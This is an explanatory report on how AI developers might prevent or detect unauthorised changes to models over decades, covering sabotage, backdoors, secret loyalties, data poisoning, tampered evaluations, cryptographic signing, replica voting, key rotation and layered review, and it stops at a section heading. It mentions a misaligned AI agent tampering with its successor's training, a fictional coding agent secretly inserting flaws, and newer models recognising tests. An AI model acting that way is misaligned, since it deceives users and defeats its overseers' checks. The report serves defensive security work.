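# Can an AGI developer prevent unauthorised changes to its models over the long term?

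## What counts as an unauthorised alteration, and what "reliably" requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that could do most of the intellectual work people now do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build it, and a government agency might one day try too. An AGI will consist largely of computer files, and anyone who can change those files can change how the system behaves for everyone who relies on it. Such a change is an unauthorised alteration if nobody entitled to approve it has approved it.

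Computer security specialists have dealt with tampering for decades, but AI models make the job harder. Ordinary software consists of instructions that programmers can read. A model learns its behaviour from enormous quantities of data, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that an attacker who corrupts the data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. A developer would also have to protect its models for as long as people depended on them. That could mean decades, through changes of staff, hardware and ownership and many generations of model.

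### The parts of a model's code

"Code" here means everything that determines how a model behaves. The central part is the weights, which the American research organisation RAND (2024) describes as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. But a model with the same weights can behave very differently depending on the components around them, and someone could tamper with any of those components too.

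| Part | What it does | An example of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's outputs | An intruder swaps the approved file for a version trained elsewhere |
| Training data | Supplies the examples from which the model learns | An outsider plants text on public websites that the developer later collects |
| Training software | Filters the data and runs the training | An engineer weakens the filter that should throw out planted text |
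| Serving software | Loads the weights and wraps each user's message in a template | Someone edits the template so that it adds a hidden instruction to every conversation |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before any user's message | An employee inserts a line that tilts the model's answers on one political subject |
| Evaluation tools | Test whether a model is fit for release | Someone changes the scoring so that a damaged model passes |

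Some unauthorised alterations take much more effort than others. Changing a system prompt means editing a few lines of plain English, as someone did to xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025. Swapping the weights requires access to the machines that serve the model and the means to train a convincing substitute, but Banerjee notes that it bypasses every precaution the developer took with its data. Crude damage to the weights is probably the least worrying case, because it is easy to detect. A block of weights set to zero is visible on inspection, and random noise raises the model's error rate above the figure the developer logged when it saved the file.

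The planted web page is hard to classify because nobody has broken in and the developer itself collected the page. Banerjee and Aarne's definition covers this case, since they want systems free from "secret or unauthorized modifications". A developer that approves a dataset without knowing what somebody has hidden in it has not approved the hidden part.

### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Security specialists call freedom from unauthorised change *integrity*, and they separate it from confidentiality (keeping something secret) and availability (keeping it running). A spy who copies the weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the model unchanged. An employee who alters the system prompt without permission breaches integrity, even if no secret leaks. An attacker who floods a data centre with traffic until it stops responding damages only availability.

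Most of the published work on protecting frontier models concerns theft. RAND's study covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not integrity or availability. Banerjee and Aarne complain that integrity has no equivalent framework. Some defences against theft also hinder tampering, such as using a network with no outside connection, but others don't. RAND observes that the size of the weights, which run to terabytes, makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. A developer can exploit this by limiting how much data can leave the building, but that limit would not stop an insider from changing forty words of a prompt.

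Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve the attacker. The mildest form of subversion they describe is a consistent political slant. Backdoors and secret loyalties are worse. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A model with a secret loyalty works for an undisclosed master without a trigger.

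The division matters because it affects who is likely to notice the alteration. A sabotaged model does worse at its job, so a developer that runs regular performance tests has a fair chance of noticing. But Banerjee concedes that sabotage could spoil real work without lowering test scores, and that a falling score does not reveal its cause. His historical example is Stuxnet, the malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. A subverted model, by contrast, may do its job well every time its developer checks.

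### Who might do it

Most lists of possible attackers start with outside intruders. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers, and that terrorist groups might try something cruder, such as planting corrupted data in public sources. They leave out criminal gangs because tampering pays poorly compared with ransomware or selling stolen weights. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

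Staff have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak. A foreign intelligence service may have recruited them, so the distinction between insiders and outsiders isn't always clear. Data for the later stages of training comes mostly from private sources, so mainly insiders are in a position to tamper with it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less carefully than what they scrape from the web.

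Leaders are insiders too, but fewer people can refuse them. A chief executive can often override a security control, present unusual access as a business need and influence the review that follows. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for particular scrutiny because, they argue, a sudden jump in capability would give them the temptation and the opportunity to make a powerful model loyal to themselves.

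AI agents are the newest potential source of unauthorised changes. Developers already use their own models to write code and help with research, and a model with goals its developer didn't intend could tamper with the training of its successor. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat, though the first draft of their standard has no measures specific to such models.

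### Hashes, signatures, checkpoints and provenance records

One old and well-understood tool for detecting tampering is the hash, a short value that a program computes from a file. In practice, changing any part of the file, even one digit in one weight, changes the hash. A developer can therefore record the hash of an approved model, recompute it later from the copy answering users, and compare the two.

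Comparing a model file's hash with a recorded value catches alterations, unless an intruder can replace both the file and the recorded value. Digital signatures address this weakness. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder approved that exact file. An intruder can still replace the file but cannot forge the signature without stealing the private key. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends these tools for the data behind AI systems. It advises signing the original data, having whoever makes each later revision sign that revision, and choosing signature schemes that a future quantum computer could not break.

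During training, the weights are supposed to change at every step, so Banerjee and Aarne note that there is no stable reference hash to check them against. A developer can save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments, and hash and sign those. Between checkpoints, it has to rely on a provenance record, a log of the data, code and approvals that went into the model. The fullest record would include the weights before and after every step, the batch of data used and the random seeds. Storing all of this quickly becomes impractical. As an illustration, saving a two-terabyte model at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne would like training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly, but they describe this as a matter for research.

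A developer can sign both a dataset and the finished weights, but the signatures don't prove that the weights were trained on that dataset. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists this as an unsolved problem because there is no efficient way to prove the connection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points to recent cryptographic work on proving that a model came from a specified training process, which may solve the problem.

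A more ordinary failing is to leave some files unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on models in public repositories, where publishers commonly sign the weights but not the accompanying templates and settings. The attackers altered a template, and every signature remained valid. Signing the whole bundle, and verifying it whenever the model runs, would have stopped them. A closed developer may manage its files more carefully than a public repository does, but its signatures also protect only the files they cover.

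### Preventing, detecting and reversing a change

None of these tools stops anybody from changing a file. Prevention depends on access controls and on multi-party authorisation, in which software or hardware stops any one person from making a given change alone. Hashes and signatures mostly help detect changes, and only if somebody runs the comparison. Banerjee points out that a developer may have all the records it needs to detect tampering and never look at them, and he would not be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped the checks.

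To reverse a change, a developer needs an earlier version that it has good reason to believe is sound. How old that version must be depends on the dwell time, the interval between an alteration and its discovery. In a fictional scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, a company takes nine months to discover that its coding agent has been inserting flaws into customers' software. A developer that is poor at prevention could still do tolerably well overall if it caught changes within hours and had clean copies ready. With a dwell time of years, the clean copies may be several model generations out of date.

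All of this assumes that someone can say which changes are legitimate. US law, as quoted in the *information security* entry of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the field as protection from "unauthorized" access, modification and so on, which presupposes a person or body with the right to authorise. Cryptography cannot establish who has that right. Legitimate retraining changes a model's hash just as sabotage does, and a valid signature shows that someone used a particular key but not that they were entitled to it. US criminal law is also unsettled on this point. Banerjee and Aarne believe no court has tested whether the main computer-crime statute covers employees who subvert a model through access their employer gave them. If a chief executive properly approves making a model secretly loyal to him, the company's own rules may count the change as authorised,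 but Banerjee and Aarne's definition would still count it as a breach because it is secret.

### Putting a number on "reliably"

Developers and standard-setters tend to describe security in words rather than numbers. Thiergart and colleagues define their highest level as one that "could plausibly thwart" the best-resourced attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to make theft of its weights "extremely difficult", and marks it down for not giving a number. This vagueness may not matter much over one year, but it matters a great deal over a century.

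Let *p* be the chance, in any one year, that somebody makes an alteration and gets away with it undetected. Suppose for now that *p* stays constant and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*T*, and so the chance of at least one undetected alteration is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

| Yearly chance *p* | At least one in 30 years | At least one in 100 years |
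|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.35% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.105% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

A developer that wants 90% confidence of going a century without an undetected unauthorised change therefore needs *p* to be about 0.105% or lower, roughly one undetected success in 950 years. If the risk is spread evenly and independently over the six parts of the code listed above, each part can contribute only about 0.0175%. Detection can greatly reduce *p*. If attackers have a 5% chance each year of making a change, a developer that catches 98% of such changes brings *p* down to 0.1%.

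These are illustrations. Nobody appears to have measured *p* for any AI developer, and it is hard to see how anyone could at present. Hydrologists use the same formula, and USGS's *100-Year Flood* (2010), a handout from the US Geological Survey, gives the same 26% chance of flooding over a 30-year mortgage for a house with a 1% chance each year. But hydrologists estimate that 1% from river records. They need at least ten years of data, according to USGS's *100 year flood* page, and they revise the estimate when a dam or a new town alters the flow. Undetected alterations leave no such record. Even if developers could be certain of twenty years between them without an unauthorised alteration, that would rule out only values of *p* above about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out anything above 0.105% would take about 2,800 such years.

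The assumption that years are independent and carry constant risk is also doubtful. An attacker who gets in one year may keep a way back for the next, and controls can lapse. If the annual probability *p* began at 0.05% and doubled every twenty years, the chance of at least one undetected alteration in a century would be about 27%, against 5% if *p* stayed constant. Improvement helps less if it comes late. If *p* began at 1% and halved every twenty years, the chance over the century would still be 32%, with more than half of that risk falling in the first two decades.

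## The case that digital copies can be kept exact for centuries

Few organisations could hold the yearly risk of a secret change near 0.1% for a century. That aim is more reasonable for a computer file, because people can copy it without loss and check decades later that the copies still match. The most ambitious form of this argument is in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), where Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman claim that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They were writing about the future of civilisation. A company guarding its models for several decades needs far less, but it would rely on several of the same steps.

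### From exact copies to lasting goals

Writing preserves goals only roughly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that new technology has created. An AGI that understood its founders' goals could answer such questions, and its weights are numbers in a file. Computers store those numbers as discrete values, so small errors don't build up from one copy to the next the way they do when someone photocopies a photocopy. Error-correcting codes add spare data that computers use to restore damaged bits. For a long file, they can make the chance of an error as small as anyone likes with a modest amount of extra storage. Copies in different countries protect against fires and earthquakes.

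The institution then needs an AGI that pursues the stored goal. Finnveden and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to ensure this. They expect a solution given enough time, partly because an institution without rivals would need only human-level AI and could use slow, expensive methods to inspect it.

An AGI that starts out loyal might not stay loyal, because a system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning could change its goals as well as its knowledge. Error correction would not prevent this, because the computer is carrying out the change correctly. The proposed remedy is to keep an untouched copy of the original and start it afresh for each important decision. The institution could brief several fresh copies in different orders and check whether they reach the same conclusion. It could also frequently reset its working systems to a tested state, and have less experienced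 copies supervise the ones that had learned the most.

Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume it has uncontested military and economic dominance and can run as many loyal AGIs as it needs to watch anyone who might threaten it. They make exceptions for alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources and an unforeseen physical upheaval of the whole universe.

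The philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his version, an AGI enforces a constitution, and copies of its weights are stored in several places. Its operators periodically reload the original to check that later versions still adhere to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. He adds that the scheme wouldn't require world dominance, since a single country could do this within its own borders, and two countries could bind themselves by treaty if each could verify the other's AIs.

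MacAskill adds that nobody needs permanent security at the outset. A government that can entrench itself for ten years may use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The same approach would help a developer. If it runs a 5% risk of an undetected alteration in its first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before but carries half the risk, the total risk stays below 10% however long the series continues. This is demanding, though, because the yearly risk has to fall by about three-quarters from each period to the next.

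Finnveden and colleagues call their claims about storing information and resisting disruption solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, where they say they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of change. They argue that such institutions are feasible but do not claim that anyone is likely to build one. MacAskill says he is not confident that the events he describes will occur.

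The larger difficulty for a developer is that the argument assumes a dominant institution. Finnveden and colleagues say that redundantly stored information could still be lost through a worldwide catastrophe or intentional action, and they rely on the dominant institution and its surveillance to prevent intentional action. A company has no such power over the people who might tamper with its models. Its engineers resign, rivals hire them, and foreign governments spy on it. Finnveden and colleagues also say that their main uncertainty about threats to a dominant institution is cybersecurity. The argument is therefore much stronger against decay and accident than against deliberate tampering, which worries developers most. It also concerns a future AGI with well-understood goals, not today's AI agents.

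### How replicas repair one another

Librarians have built a system, LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), that has to withstand both decay and tampering. When academic journals moved to the web, libraries stopped owning copies and began renting access to the publishers' copies. LOCKSS lets each library keep its own copy on a cheap computer. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes how these computers check their copies against one another without a central authority.

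From time to time, a library's computer polls a random sample of other libraries' computers about something it holds, typically a year's run of a journal. Each replies with a fresh hash of its own copy. If the replies overwhelmingly agree with the polling computer's copy, nothing happens until the next poll. If they overwhelmingly disagree, it fetches a replacement from one of the computers that disagreed and counts again. If the result is in between, it raises an alarm for a person to investigate. In *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, a later account of the design, polls typically take place every three months, and a computer that disagrees with 80% of the votes treats its own copy as corrupt.

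CLOCKSS, an archive that publishers and libraries run together, uses the same software. According to its documentation from the mid-2010s, it had twelve machines that each polled every item about once every 100 days, so one of an item's twelve copies was checked roughly every eight days. Every vote mixes new random numbers into the hash, so a machine with an altered file can't repeat an answer it saved while the file was sound. An AI developer would want the same precaution for the servers that run its models.

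Maniatis and colleagues simulated a patient attacker trying to replace a document throughout a network of 1,000 computers. The attacker captured a share of them at the start and had unlimited computing power. It had the captured machines follow the rules for up to twenty years to gain influence, then vote for the false version whenever it was sure of winning. In the best-defended configuration, an attacker who began with up to 34% of the machines never did irrecoverable damage, which the designers defined as having more than half the network captured or corrupted. With a starting share of 35% to 40%, the highest tested, the attacker did such damage in at most 12% of runs.

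The designers ran these simulations themselves and left out some attacks, such as hijacking the messages between honest machines. The result is still encouraging, because the defence doesn't depend on any one computer being secure. Much of the protection comes from the system's slowness, since an attacker cannot speed up the polls and has to wait for invitations, while honest machines with corrupted copies keep calling polls that may repair those copies.

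An AI developer could easily adopt LOCKSS's polling, since a model of a few terabytes fits on ordinary hardware, but it would find it harder to keep the copies independent. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* warns that a single organisation, software instance or group of administrators with control over every copy threatens all the copies at once. A developer that stores its weights in twelve data centres under one team of administrators is protected against a fire at any one of them, but hardly at all against that team. It could give copies to outside custodians, but each extra copy is another that a spy could steal. Libraries worry less about theft because LOCKSS sends a repair only to a computer that has already shown it once held the same material.

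### Three copies over a century

Some simple arithmetic shows how much replication can achieve. Suppose a developer keeps three copies of a model, that each has an independent 1% chance of corruption every month, and that software compares them at the end of each month and overwrites any copy that the other two outvote. This fails if at least two copies go bad in the same month. The monthly chance of that is

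3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0298%.

A century has 1,200 months, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000298)^1200, or about 30%. A single unrepaired copy would have about a six-in-a-million chance of lasting that long.

More copies help a great deal, and so does a trusted hash, which is a record of the approved file's hash that no attacker has been able to change. With a trusted hash, the developer needs only one intact copy rather than a majority, because the intact copy's hash will match the record and an altered copy's won't.

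| Copies | Chance that majority repair fails within a century | Chance of failure with a trusted hash |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 1.2% | about 1 in 8 million |
| 7 | 0.04% | about 1 in 80 billion |

A 1% monthly chance is pessimistic for ordinary decay. In over 200 machine-years of testing, Maniatis and colleagues saw undetected errors affect the polls of one computer. At that rate, about 0.5% a year, three copies with majority repair would have about a 0.06% chance of failing in a century.

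If the developer compared the three copies in the main example once a year instead of once a month, damage would have longer to accumulate, and the chance of failure over the century would rise from 30% to 97%. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker et al., 2005) used a more detailed model and concluded that the most important measures are to detect hidden faults quickly, automate repairs and make the copies more independent.

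Comparing copies protects against random damage better than against tampering. If two of three copies decay at random, they will almost certainly differ from each other, so the comparison finds no majority and someone can investigate. But if an intruder alters two copies in the same way, they will match, and the repair software will overwrite the one good copy. A trusted hash prevents this. Nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash, so a developer can share the hash far more freely than the weights, and universities, regulators and rival companies could all keep it. The stored hash also needs care, since it can decay like any other file. The LOCKSS designers decided against storing hashes on write-once discs because they found such discs at least as unreliable as ordinary disks.

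The calculation's weak point is its assumption that copies fail independently. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an event that damages every copy at once, such as a flaw in storage software that all the sites share, or a mistake by an administrator with credentials for every site. The chance of at least one such event in a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, whether the developer has three copies or seventy. This risk alone would use up nearly all of the 10% that the previous section allowed for a century. A trusted hash would reveal the damage but could not restore the file if no intact copy remained.

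Engineers have often overlooked failures that affect many copies at once. David Rosenthal, one of the designers of LOCKSS, argues in *Correlated Failures* (2021) that models based on disk failure rates are "wildly optimistic" because they ignore events such as ransomware attacks and solar storms. He cites research that traced only about half of storage failures to the disks. The rest arose between the disk and the processor, in equipment that handles data from many disks. A second storage system with different software and staff will give an AI developer more protection than a tenth copy in the first system.

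### Keeping a signing key for decades

Digital signatures raise another problem, because the private key has to stay secret. The LOCKSS designers argued that a key is likely to leak over many decades and that recovering from a leak is extraordinarily difficult, so they built their system to work without long-term secrets. The key's owner also can't protect it by keeping many copies that check one another, as LOCKSS does with journals, because each copy is another chance of a leak.

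The usual solution is to replace the key at intervals. The internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into numerical addresses, is a well-documented example. Signatures let a computer check whether a DNS answer is genuine, and the chain of signatures ends at a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, is now completing the second replacement of that key.

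To replace a key, ICANN first publishes the new one in a list signed with the old one, according to slides from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers. After a waiting period, ICANN begins signing with the new key, and later it marks the old one as revoked. Resolvers, the computers that check signatures, trust a new key automatically only after it has appeared in the list for 30 days, which gives people time to notice a forged one.

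IANA, the ICANN department responsible for these records, published the current replacement key in July 2024 (*Update to DNSSEC trust anchors*, 2024) and added it to the DNS on 11 January 2025. The new key is due to take over on 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, and ICANN plans to revoke the old one in January 2027. In July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers sending it data had adopted the new key. Duane Wessels of the internet company Verisign and Roy Arends of ICANN report in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the work has been largely invisible to the public.

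This is good evidence that an organisation can replace a critical key without breaking what depends on it. However, ICANN originally meant to replace the key every three years, and the next change will come eight years after the one in 2018. A timeline from NOG.fi, a forum for Finnish network operators, lists the reasons for the delays. The first replacement slipped from 2017 to 2018 because the measurements of readiness were unclear. The second was due in 2021, but the pandemic stopped the people who attend the key ceremonies from travelling. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware holding it was nearing the end of its life.

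No attacker caused these delays. A developer should expect similar delays, and it will have to replace algorithms as well as keys. ICANN is already considering replacing the root key's algorithm. Its consultation report, *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), records twelve responses, ranging from broad support to technical concerns.

A developer's task is harder than ICANN's in one respect. DNS signatures are short-lived and the operators constantly make new ones, whereas a developer may want to verify in 2076 a model that it signed in 2026. Before each old key or algorithm becomes unsafe, the developer has to check every archived model against its old signature and sign it again, and someone could substitute a file at that moment. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each key replacement carried a 0.5% chance of an undetected substitution. Replacing the key every eight years would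 mean 12 replacements in a century and a total risk of about 6%. Replacing it every three years would mean 33 replacements and a total risk of about 15%, though a thief would have less time to steal and use each key. Frequent replacement is therefore not necessarily safer. Outside holders of the original hash would reduce the danger, since they could check the file against it before and after each re-signing.

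### Faithful copies of a bad version

The measures described so far protect the file that the developer approved, including any flaws in it. If somebody had already tampered with that file, perhaps by planting a backdoor during training, every copy would contain the backdoor, and the copies would still match and have valid signatures. If there was a 5% chance that the model was compromised when the developer signed it, seven copies and a trusted hash will leave that chance at 5% a hundred years later. Repair could even restore a flaw that an engineer had removed from one copy without going through the approval process.

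LOCKSS gives some protection against a bad original because many libraries collect the same article independently. If an attacker alters one library's download, its copy won't match the others. But if the publisher issues a false article to everyone, the libraries will all preserve the false version. The same could happen with an AI model, which normally has only one publisher. Repeating the training elsewhere might provide an independent version, but it would be enormously expensive, and the result would match only if the developer had made its training exactly repeatable.

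Finnveden and colleagues accept that stability can preserve bad values as well as good ones. They propose testing systems thoroughly before trusting them and, if the science allows, inspecting their internal computations for hidden goals. Their approach therefore depends on these checks, in which they have less confidence than in digital storage. They also point out that a system might behave badly only on inputs that its testers cannot practically generate.

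If a model has been compromised, keeping an exact copy at least preserves the evidence. Investigators in 2050 could examine the same file that the developer released in 2026, using tools that did not exist at the time. They could not do this if the developer had since changed or deleted the file.

### Models that keep changing

The other objection is that developers retrain, adjust and replace their models, so the model in use soon differs legitimately from any stored original. The LOCKSS designers could make their system slow because a journal article never needs to change quickly, but AI companies compete on how fast they improve their products.

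The case for exact copying is strong when a developer freezes a model. A hospital or a court might well prefer a model that stays the same for ten years. If the developer keeps training the model, exact copying protects each version only between its approval and its replacement. The developer then has to show that each new version is a faithful successor to the last, which it can't do with a hash.

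Finnveden and colleagues propose letting the original judge its successors. This works best if the judge is at least as capable as the system it judges. Otherwise the newer system might recognise a test that the older one had judged realistic, or take a harmful action whose purpose the older one didn't understand. They suggest raising capability in small steps and using many copies of the older system to check each decision of the newer one. An institution that was still worried could stop improving its AI, or even halt technological progress altogether, but a company with competitors can do neither.

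Small steps also require many approvals. A developer that replaces its model once a year will approve 100 successors in a century, so the previous section's limit of about 0.105% a year becomes the limit for each approval. If the developer replaces the model every three months, the limit falls to about 0.026%. The developer's checks would have to improve as its releases became more frequent, but commercial pressure probably weakens them.

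Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, takes the point about competition further in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection needs only variation among individuals, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how well the variants spread, and he expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. He predicts that companies and armies will adopt whichever systems give them an advantage, and that later systems will resemble the successful ones. Over many rounds, he argues, this will favour AIs that are good at gaining influence, whatever their designers intended.

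Finnveden and colleagues reply that error correction can reduce mistakes in digital copies to practically nothing. Biological viruses evolve because cells make occasional mistakes when they copy genetic material, and selection acts on those mistakes. A million exact copies of one model have no differences for selection to act on, so copying alone can't make a model evolve into something else. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that copies could still diverge as they learned from different experiences, and propose resetting them often to prevent this.

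This reply works for a frozen model but is much weaker for an industry, because the variation Hendrycks has in mind doesn't depend on copying errors. Rival developers create it deliberately whenever they train a new model, and customers select among the models when they switch. A company that froze its model to prevent drift could lose its market to one that did not. Most of the resulting changes would be authorised, since each developer would approve its own updates, so selection could carry models far from their original behaviour without any unauthorised change. Competition would also keep developers retraining, and each round would give an insider another opportunity to secretly alter the model before it is signed.

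## The case that layered controls can stop unauthorised changes

A developer that keeps retraining its models has to protect the process that produces each new version, as well as the finished file. Security engineers, who have long experience with such processes, don't expect any single control to stop every attacker. They use several in sequence, so that an attacker who gets past the first still has to get past the others.

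An engineer at an AI company might make a small, legitimate change to improve its model's answers about tax law, such as rewriting thirty lines of the program that picks examples for the later stages of training. Before the company releases the retrained model to the public, someone could add to her edit, replace it or use it to hide another change.

### Review and build

When an engineer submits an edit to the company's code repository, the repository won't accept it until a second engineer approves. This is the most common form of multi-party authorisation. Neither the engineer nor a thief with her password can change the program alone.

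Suppose, for illustration, that 40 people can change the training software, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of working for an attacker. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18%. If every change needs a second person's agreement, the attacker needs at least two, and the chance of that is only 1.7%. Cutting the group to ten people would lower the chance of two to 0.11%. Keeping all 40 and requiring a third person's agreement would lower the risk about as much. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a corrupt engineer may recruit a colleague. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues adapt for AI developers, suggests rotating the people who approve changes to make collusion harder.

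A dishonest engineer doesn't need an accomplice if she can fool an honest reviewer. Two of her thirty lines might let through examples that the old program rejected, and a busy colleague could easily miss them. Separation of duties limits the damage. If a different team maintains the filter that checks the selected examples, the engineer would have to get past software that she can't edit and may never have seen. Banerjee and Aarne would also divide the filters among teams, with one looking for spam, for example, and another for hidden messages.

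A build system turns the source code that the reviewer read into the program that computers run, and an intruder in that system can insert something that appears nowhere in the source code. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence did this to the software company SolarWinds, which discovered it in 2020. The usual defence is a build system that ordinary engineers cannot alter and that signs a record of which source code went into each program.

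Google's data centres run on Borg, software that assigns programs to machines. A check called Binary Authorization for Borg determines whether a program may start. Each service has a policy, which can require that a second engineer reviewed the code and that a trusted system built the program from it. If the program's signed record doesn't satisfy the policy, Borg does not run it. Teams new to the system can start in a mode that only records violations, and Google also rechecks programs that are already running. In 2021 Google said it had used the system for more than eight years and required it for all its production work.

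Google's system is probably the best evidence that a very large company can enforce code review automatically without bringing its work to a halt. But the check confirms only that a program went through the proper process, which may have missed a flaw. The system also has an emergency override, because engineers sometimes have to repair a failing service at once. Each use of the override leaves a record, but the unapproved program may run for some time before anyone examines that record. Google designed the system for programs and their settings, so a model's weights need further records linking them to a particular training run.

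### The training run

The approved program now selects its examples, and someone could alter the resulting dataset before training starts. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping datasets on write-once storage, which lets a computer save a file but never change it. They also recommend that the developer periodically recompute the files' hashes and log every filter and transformation. The provenance record should give the address and date for text from the web and identify the model for text that a model wrote.

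Write-once storage preserves whatever the developer puts on it, so the developer needs to check the data first. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data to wait in a separate area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing what the software flags. They would also record which version of the screening software examined each item, so the developer can rescreen old data when a better version appears. They concede that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. The next section covers poisoned training data.

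An insider could also target the filters, since weakening one can let through poison that somebody else planted. Banerjee and Aarne suggest adding test samples that a working filter should catch. If the samples get through, somebody may have tampered with the filter. But a careful insider would try to make sure the weakened filter still caught the test samples.

Once training begins, a person with access to the machines could edit the weights directly or change the settings that control how the model learns. To prevent this, Thiergart and colleagues propose a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network that holds every system with direct access to the most sensitive models. Only tested and signed programs may run there. Engineers cannot open a session and type commands, which researchers often do when something goes wrong. Less constrained research, including experiments that AI models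 write and run, happens elsewhere on the network.

An enclave restricts which programs can touch the weights, but it doesn't show that those programs did the right calculation. A hash can't show this either, since the weights are still changing and there is no approved version to compare them with.

Repeatable training would solve much of this problem. The developer would save checkpoints at intervals and log the order of the data, the random seeds and a hash of the weights at every step. At 32 bytes each, 100,000 hashes would take up only 3.2 megabytes. An auditor could then load one checkpoint, rerun the training up to the next, and compare the hashes. Yonadav Shavit proposed similar spot checks in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) to verify compliance with rules on large training runs.

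Rerunning everything would double the cost of training, so the auditor would have to rerun only a sample. Suppose a run has 100 stretches between checkpoints and the auditor reruns five at random. If an intruder interfered in ten stretches, the auditor has a 42% chance of rerunning at least one of them. If the intruder interfered in only one, the chance is 5%.

Unfortunately, computers don't normally repeat a large training run exactly. They round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, because the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes to 1. The thousands of chips used in a large run may add their numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting differences grow as training goes on.

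Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh made progress on this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). They repeated training runs exactly across three types of Nvidia chip by calculating at higher precision, rounding the results, and recording which way borderline values were rounded. Their largest model had 117 million weights, and the largest models today are more than a thousand times bigger. No developer appears to have published an exact repeat of a training run at that scale. An exact repeat would also reproduce the effects of any poisoned examples in the approved data.

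### From checkpoint to public release

When the run ends, the developer can hash and sign the resulting checkpoint. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a tool that hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. If anyone later changes, adds or removes a file, the folder will no longer match the manifest. A signed manifest would defeat the attack on unsigned templates described earlier, as long as the templates were in the folder. Publishers can sign with their own keys or use Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an online identity and records the signature in a public log.

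In 2024, NIST published guidance on developing generative AI securely, extending its general advice for software companies. It recommends protecting training data and weights from unauthorised modification, checking data for signs of tampering before use, and supplying hashes or signatures with a model. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify what level of attacker these measures should withstand.

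The retrained model next goes to the evaluators. An insider could change the scoring, leak the questions to the people training the model, or have the evaluators test one checkpoint while the company releases another. The last is the easiest to prevent, because the evaluators can put the checkpoint's hash in their signed report. Separation of duties helps with the first two, since an engineer who wants her improvement released shouldn't control the test of whether it works. Banerjee and Aarne propose running automated tests at every checkpoint, which might show roughly when an alteration occurred, but clean results cover only the behaviour that the tests provoked.

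Banerjee and Aarne would then require several people to authorise the release, and someone independent to confirm that the released model matches the approved checkpoint. A log would record who approved the release, which tests the model had passed and how it was supposed to behave. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the company's most capable models. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions on these recommendations, but this isn't multi-party authorisation in the strict sense, because leadership can reject the group's advice.

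### The copy that answers users

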